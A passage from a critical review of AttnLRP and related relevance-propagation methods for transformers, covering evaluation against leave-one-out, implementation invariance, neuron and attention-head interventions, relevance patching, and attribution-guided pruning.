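ALTI-Logit, a method from another group, also holds attention constant and tracks each layer's contribution to the final score. The larger Llama and GPT-2 models showed the same pattern as the small ones. Arras and colleagues could not explain this pattern. Achtibat and colleagues had argued that AttnLRP's lead grows with the number of non-linear operations, and the results for Llama, which has gated layers, are consistent with this. But BERT and GPT-2 both lack gates, and AttnLRP did better than constant attention on one and worse on the other.

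*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) found little practical difference between the two methods. Changing the tokens that either method ranked highest fixed all 60 of the language model failures tested, which came from realistic benchmarks. AttnLRP's scores were more concentrated, but the paper concludes that either method is adequate.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the most direct criticism in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. Leave-one-out removes each token in turn and measures how the output changes. They compared these changes with relevance scores for BERT on two sets of film reviews. On the short texts of the SST dataset, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, it was 0.25 and 0.26. Applying CP-LRP's treatment to only some layers helped most in the middle and later ones. They conclude that the softmax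 rule is a major source of error.

The SST gap is large, but the experiment does not fully support the conclusion. Switching to CP-LRP removes the softmax rule and also sends all the relevance to the values instead of half, so either change could explain the gap.

Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard. If a review calls a film "wonderful" twice, removing one of the two words may change nothing, and both get a score near zero. In the same paper's perturbation tests, leave-one-out did worse than both versions of LRP:

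| | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.79 | 6.75 |

The better method therefore depends on whether we care about removing one token or many, and for many tokens it also depends on the dataset. You and colleagues list among their limitations the narrow range of models and the possibility that masking tokens produces unusual inputs. They also describe the softmax rule as conserving relevance, which is true only if we include the bias. Arras and colleagues state that the rule does not conserve relevance between the softmax's outputs and inputs.

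### Scores that depend on how the formula is written

You and colleagues also object to the product rule. If y = x₁x₂x₃ and the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, then y = 24, and splitting the relevance among all three factors at once gives each 8. But a computer may multiply them in pairs. If it computes (x₁x₂)x₃, then x₃ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), then x₁ gets the 12.

| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
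|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The function is the same in every row, so the differences can't reflect what it computes. These differences are a failure of implementation invariance. Sarpong and Commey note that specially designed LRP rules can break this property in general.

To measure the effect, You and colleagues built two small attention networks for recognising handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied queries, keys and values in different orders. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, where an invariant method would give 1. They had to leave out the softmax, because a softmax between the two multiplications fixes their order. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the attention scores of a standard transformer are arbitrary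 in this way.

But the problem does arise elsewhere in real models. LLaMa's gated layers compute SiLU(a) · b, and SiLU(a) is a product, a · σ(a), where σ(a) lies between 0 and 1. AttnLRP treats SiLU as one step, so b gets half the relevance. If the same formula were written as three factors, b would get a third. The softmax rule has a similar weakness. Adding 1 to both scores in the earlier example leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the relevances change from 0.27 and 0 to 0.54 and −0.27.

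A fixed convention would make the scores reproducible but no less arbitrary. You et al. suggest treating larger blocks of attention as a single unit, but they leave the rules for that to future work. DynamicLRP, introduced by Lee and Millan Arias (2025) in *Always Keep Your Promises*, uses smaller units instead. It defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, and applies them to whatever sequence of operations a model's code produces. This covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 architectures without custom code for each, but it also ties the scores more closely to how the code is written.

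On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP tied on the perturbation test at 1.46. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images a second to AttnLRP's 6.0, but used 1.6 gigabytes of memory to AttnLRP's 0.96. Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax in that test, so the tie is not evidence for or against AttnLRP's softmax rule.

### Relevance for positions

A transformer needs information about the order of its tokens. Some models add a position vector to each token at the input, while others, including LLaMa, rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that AttnLRP and its predecessors lose the relevance that belongs to position. Their method keeps AttnLRP's rules for the tokens and adds rules for position. It gives an added position vector its proportional share of the relevance, and it gives a rotation half, treating it as a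 factor in a product. The method then adds each token's position relevance from every layer to its ordinary relevance, keeping only the positive parts.

On film reviews with LLaMa 2-7b, this raised one perturbation measure from AttnLRP's 0.779 to 0.796. Position relevance alone reached 0.771, so it carries information about the prediction. The gain was larger on multiple-choice questions with LLaMa 3-8B (0.365 to 0.377) than on next-word prediction (0.559 to 0.562). On vision transformers, the new method was better in every test that removed the least relevant parts first, but AttnLRP was better in half of those that removed the most relevant parts first.

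The position rules alone don't account for the improvement. When Bakish and colleagues turned off the step that collects positive relevance separately from each layer, the score on the film reviews fell to 0.759, below plain AttnLRP. Keeping only positive relevance discards the evidence against an output, so the final relevance scores no longer add up to that output.

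## Finding and changing neurons and attention heads in language models

Researchers can test AttnLRP's scores for the input by removing words from the prompt. AttnLRP also scores every neuron and attention head, because relevance passes back through them, and researchers can test those scores by changing the neuron or head itself. If a researcher claims that a neuron pushed a model towards the word "Arctic", switching off that neuron should make "Arctic" less likely. If it doesn't, the claim is wrong or at least incomplete. A heatmap alone isn't enough to check the claim, because many different internal processes could produce the same map.

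Changing or removing neurons and attention heads has the same weaknesses as removing tokens. Another unit may perform the same function as the one removed, and an extreme change can put the model in an unusual state. A good experiment therefore makes the same change to other units and compares the results.

### The ice bear and the candy store

In an early demonstration, Achtibat and colleagues studied how Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, continued "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". They ranked the model's feed-forward neurons by their relevance to that word. Past the first three layers, most of the top neurons were in the middle of the network, and neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out.

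Achtibat and his colleagues worked out what neuron 3948 does in two ways. First, they used activation maximization to find the sentences in Wikipedia summaries that activated it most strongly, and AttnLRP to highlight the words responsible. These sentences were about low temperatures. Second, they looked at the neuron's outgoing weights. When a feed-forward neuron activates, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the token's representation. Comparing that list with the model's vocabulary shows which words the neuron makes more likely. These included "freezing", "Arctic", "skiing" and "Rudolph".

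Using the same steps on the prompt "Children love to eat sugar and", the researchers found neuron 5687 in layer 18, which promotes words about candy and temptation. They then switched off neuron 3948 and strongly amplified neuron 5687. The model completed the slightly reworded prompt "Ice bears live in the" with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a third neuron, which responds to dryness and sand, changed the completion to "desert".

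Achtibat and colleagues report no success rate for such edits and no comparison with other neurons. They also made both changes at once, so we can't tell what switching off the "cold" neuron did. Amplifying the "candy" neuron might have been enough, since its weights add candy words to the output whenever it is active. Amplifying it tests the interpretation of its outgoing weights more than the relevance score. A better test of the score would be to switch off neuron 3948 alone, over many prompts about cold places, and compare the effect with that of switching off equally active neurons with low relevance.

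This hand-picked example shows that relevance can lead a researcher to a neuron with a recognisable theme, and that changing a couple of neurons can redirect an answer, but it can't show how often this works. The paper illustrates a few more neurons with clear themes, including one for railways and one for teachers in unusual contexts such as misconduct cases, and leaves measuring how typical they are to future work. The documentation of LXT, the AttnLRP software, includes the stronger claim that "we know exactly how important each neuron is", but the scores are exact only in the sense that they follow from the chosen rules.

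### Heads for context and heads for memory

Kahardipraja and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on attention heads. They studied models that answer questions using a supplied document, and asked which heads draw on the document and which on facts learned in training. To tell the two apart, they used documents with false answers. For example, one document describes Mike Tyson as a former firefighter, so a model asked about his work can answer "firefighter" from the document or "boxer" from its training.

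They measured each head's relevance in two settings. In the open-book setting, the model had a document with a false answer, and they explained that false answer. In the closed-book setting, it had no document, and they explained the true answer in cases where the model got it right. A head's score R is the positive relevance of its output, summed over all tokens, and the heads are then sorted by the difference D:

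D = average R (open book) − average R (closed book)

The 100 heads with the highest D are the "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest are the "parametric heads". Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. The researchers dropped negative relevance because this separated the two groups more clearly, but as a result the method can miss a head that suppresses the remembered answer.

The researchers then ablated the heads by setting their attention weights to zero. They measured recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 20 heads of the type expected to matter in a given setting cut recall by 13.86% to 63.84%, depending on the setting and dataset. Removing 100 cut it by 44.26% to 68.66%, while removing random heads barely changed it.

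Random heads are an easy baseline to beat, since most heads probably do little for any one question. An earlier method, which picks heads by how strongly they attend to the answer in the text, is a more informative comparison. Removing 100 of the heads it picked did about as much damage as removing 20 in-context heads. One reason may be that many heads attend heavily to the first token regardless of the text, which makes attention weights hard to interpret. The study did not try choosing heads by gradients or CP-LRP, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from AttnLRP's own rules.

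Kahardipraja and colleagues chose the heads using NQ-Swap, which pairs real Google queries with altered Wikipedia passages. Removing the same heads also hurt performance on a second dataset, TriviaQA. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B showed similar patterns. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, so it's unclear from these results whether the heads matter for other tasks, such as summarising a report.

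The roles of the two groups are not fully separate. Removing parametric heads had little effect when the model had a document, and slightly raised recall on the false documents, presumably because the model's memory interfered less. But removing in-context heads also hurt closed-book answers, where the model had no document. The researchers attribute this to some of these heads processing the question itself.

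To check this, they looked at where each head's relevance came from. Because AttnLRP gives the attention weights a share of the relevance, it can show how much a head contributed by attending to particular words. They called the heads with the most relevance on the question "task heads" and those with the most on the answer in the text "retrieval heads". Relevance on the question peaked in the middle layers, and relevance on the answer peaked later. This order makes sense, since a model has to process the question before it can locate the answer. Most task and retrieval heads were also strong in-context heads, but some task heads in Mistral and Gemma scored as parametric.

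### Moving a head's output into another prompt

Ablation shows that the model needs a head but not what the head does. Kahardipraja and colleagues therefore tried to make heads perform their supposed function in contexts that didn't call for it. They compiled 4,255 short biographies from Wikidata, each with a birth date, birthplace, place of education and occupation.

To study task heads, Achtibat and his coauthors gave the model a biography followed by a question, such as where the person was educated, and saved each head's output at the last token, which they call a function vector. They then scaled these vectors to two or three times their original size and inserted them into the model as it processed a different biography with no question. Given a biography of Tim Berners-Lee and the vectors for the education question, Llama answered "The Queen's College".

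For parametric heads, the researchers took the vectors from an unfinished sentence about one person and inserted them into a question about another. When they inserted vectors from "John Backus was born in" into a question about Helena Bonham Carter's occupation, Llama answered "computer scientist". The original sentence was about a birthplace, so the vectors must have carried other information about Backus too.

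The researchers tested retrieval heads differently, by hiding the title of a poem in a biography, forcing the heads to attend to the title, and checking whether the model copied it out. The table gives recall as a percentage, with the result for random heads in brackets.

| Heads | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 94.75 (18.00) | 88.50 (9.50) | 88.00 (7.50) |
| Parametric | 38.84 (6.68) | 44.04 (12.95) | 34.77 (6.79) |
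| Retrieval | 93.45 (15.94) | 97.03 (8.56) | 87.36 (3.89) |

These experiments are much better than the ice bear one because they cover many cases and include controls. The evidence is strongest for task heads. The effect for parametric heads is clear but partial, even though the researchers used only people the model had already answered questions about correctly. Some results were muddled, such as a description of computer pioneer Konrad Zuse as a "British-born American television producer".

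The retrieval test is easier to pass than it looks, because the researchers added 5 to the matching scores for the title and then multiplied them by 1,000, which forces almost all of a head's attention onto it. They also picked the number of heads that gave about 90% recall on a small development set. The test shows that these heads copy what they attend to and that random heads mostly don't. It doesn't show that the model normally uses the heads this way, and the ablations are better evidence for that.

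Two papers from other groups make it more plausible that some attention heads specialise in representing the task, though neither tests AttnLRP. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ablated heads in 12 models that were learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Heads that carry function vectors mattered more than heads that find and copy repeated tokens. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* uses a different attribution method from AttnLRP to separate heads that recognise a task from heads that learn it, and also checks the result with ablations.

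### Tracing an answer to its source

In the last experiment of the attention-head study, Kahardipraja and colleagues tried to tell whether an answer came from the document or from the model's memory. For each retrieval head, they calculated how strongly its output promoted the first token of an answer, then trained a linear classifier, or probe, on these numbers. Its ROC AUC was 94% to 98% across the three models. This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen answer from the document higher than a randomly chosen one from memory, so guessing would give 50%.

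The attention weights of the same heads can also show where in the document the answer was. They identified the right token in 97% of cases for Llama, 96% for Mistral and 84% for Gemma. An ordinary AttnLRP heatmap was more accurate, at 98%, 99% and 96%. However, it needs an extra backward pass, while the probe uses only numbers the model computes anyway.

The test was quite favourable to the probe. The researchers kept only questions for which both the false answer and the remembered one were among the model's ten most likely next tokens. The false answer has replaced the true one in these documents, so searching the text for the model's answer would probably separate answers taken from the document from remembered ones well. It is harder, and more useful, to identify the source of an answer that appears in the document and that the model also knows. A text search can't help there, and the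 experiment doesn't show whether the probe could.

### Can relevance estimate causal effects?

Kahardipraja and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that feature attribution "is able to estimate causal relations". Their ablations support a modest version of this claim, since groups of high-scoring heads have a large effect on the answer. The scores are therefore a good guide to where to intervene, but the ablations don't show that the scores are right for individual heads, or that a head with twice the relevance has twice the effect.

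Relevance and ablation can also disagree when two heads do the same job. Both heads receive relevance, but removing only one leaves the answer unchanged, as with the repeated "wonderful" in the film review. In tests by You and colleagues, the match between relevance and ablation was already weak for input tokens.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison for internal units. Their standard is activation patching, which runs the model on two similar prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures how the output changes. This intervenes on the model directly but takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching approximates the result by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient, so one backward pass covers all the components. Relevance patching (RelP) does the same but replaces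 the gradient with a coefficient from LRP, the relevance divided by the activation.

Normalisation shows why attribution patching and RelP give different estimates. In the extreme case of a single number, normalising x gives x / |x|, which is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. Suppose x = 3 and we patch in −3. This changes x by −6 and lowers the output by 2. Attribution patching predicts −6 × 0 = 0, because the slope at x = 3 is zero. RelP treats the denominator as a constant 3, so it correctly predicts −6 × 1/3 = −2. If we patch in 6 instead, the output doesn't change, as attribution patching predicts, but RelP predicts an increase of 1. RelP should therefore do well when a patch changes the direction of a representation and less well when it mainly changes its size.

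Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Anna". The second prompt of each pair swapped the two people's roles. Across 100 pairs and eight models, RelP matched activation patching better than attribution patching did. The largest gap was for the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs.

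This is good evidence that LRP coefficients can approximate real interventions. It is only partly independent, since the first two authors work at the Berlin institutions where Samek also holds posts, though Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, is a co-author. It supports the attention-head study less directly, because RelP treats attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does, and so doesn't test AttnLRP's softmax rule. RelP also multiplies the coefficient by the difference in activation between two prompts, whereas ordinary relevance multiplies it by the activation itself. A component that is equally active in both prompts therefore gets a RelP score of zero but may have high relevance.

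Researchers may not need an approximation for attention heads. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) masks each head in turn on a small set of reasoning problems and records how much the loss rises, which is practical with about a thousand heads. But Llama 3.1 8B has hundreds of thousands of feed-forward neurons and billions of weights, and a method that scores them all in one backward pass has a much bigger advantage there.

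### Removing weights to shrink or correct a model

In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (2025), Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, including Achtibat, averaged each component's relevance over a set of reference texts and deleted the components with the lowest scores, without retraining the model. The choice of texts determines which components remain, so the same procedure can shrink a model, isolate the part that performs one task or remove an unwanted behaviour.

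To shrink the models, the researchers used general web text and deleted half of the weights in each row of the linear layers. They compared their method mainly with Wanda, a simpler method that scores weights by their size and the activations they receive. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Accuracy is averaged over a range of standard tasks.

| Method | Llama 2 7B perplexity | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Llama 3 8B perplexity | Llama 3 8B accuracy |
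|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.48 | 59.67 | 6.13 | 63.91 |
| Smallest weights | 16.13 | 51.26 | 206.82 | 38.77 |
| Wanda | 6.94 | 55.92 | 9.86 | 57.07 |
| LRP | 7.14 | 54.72 | 9.82 | 55.18 |

Pruning with LRP works far better than deleting the smallest weights but mostly a little worse than Wanda, which doesn't need a backward pass. Hatefi and colleagues acknowledge this and report that LRP does better than Wanda when given more reference text. If the only aim is a smaller model, these results give little reason to prefer LRP.

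LRP did better at isolating the parts of a model needed for a single task. Hatefi and colleagues pruned OPT, a language model with 125 million parameters, to see how much they could delete before it failed to complete sentences like the one about Tom and Anna. LRP found smaller working subnetworks than Wanda, gradients or activations. This is consistent with its design, since LRP, unlike Wanda, starts from a particular output.

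To remove a behaviour, Achtibat and coauthors scored each component by its relevance on general text minus its relevance on examples of the behaviour, then deleted the lowest-scoring components. For toxicity, the examples were 93 prompts to which OPT had given highly toxic responses. Deleting 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the first linear layer of each feed-forward block, lowered average toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text. Deleting about 7,000 individual weights, or 0.03%, made the model repeat itself less.

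These results are promising, but the published prompt-by-prompt results for toxicity are for the same 93 prompts that the researchers used to choose the neurons. Some improvement on those prompts is expected, so results on new prompts would be more informative. The effect varied between prompts and depended on which layers the researchers pruned. Perplexity is also a weak check for side effects. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) describes a form of attribution-guided pruning that destroyed models' ability to reason while barely changing their perplexity.

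### Newer models and the need for weights

Most of this work uses models that are small or old by current standards. In the AttnLRP paper, Achtibat and colleagues tested explanations on models up to Mixtral 8x7b, with its weights compressed to four bits, and used the 70-billion-parameter LLaMa 2 to measure computing requirements. The attention-head study used 2024 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the RelP paper used models up to Qwen2 7B. None of these models generates a long chain of reasoning before answering.

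Models that write out their reasoning before answering pose a new problem for attribution, which usually starts from the answer. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* reports that scores computed from the answer token saturate in every such model tested. This is probably because the reasoning the model has just written already makes the answer almost certain. AttnLRP can start from any token, so a researcher could explain the reasoning one step at a time, but would then have to decide which tokens to explain and how to combine thousands of maps. The same paper reports that causal importance could not be localised to groups of fewer than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancel out. If this is true more generally, neurons as easy to interpret as the one for cold will be the exception.

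All of these methods also need access to the model's weights. LRP uses the activations from every layer and a modified backward pass, and switching off a neuron means changing the model's computation. Outside researchers can do neither through a website or a paid interface. They can apply the methods to models with downloadable weights, but for closed models they depend on the developer to run the analysis or grant access.
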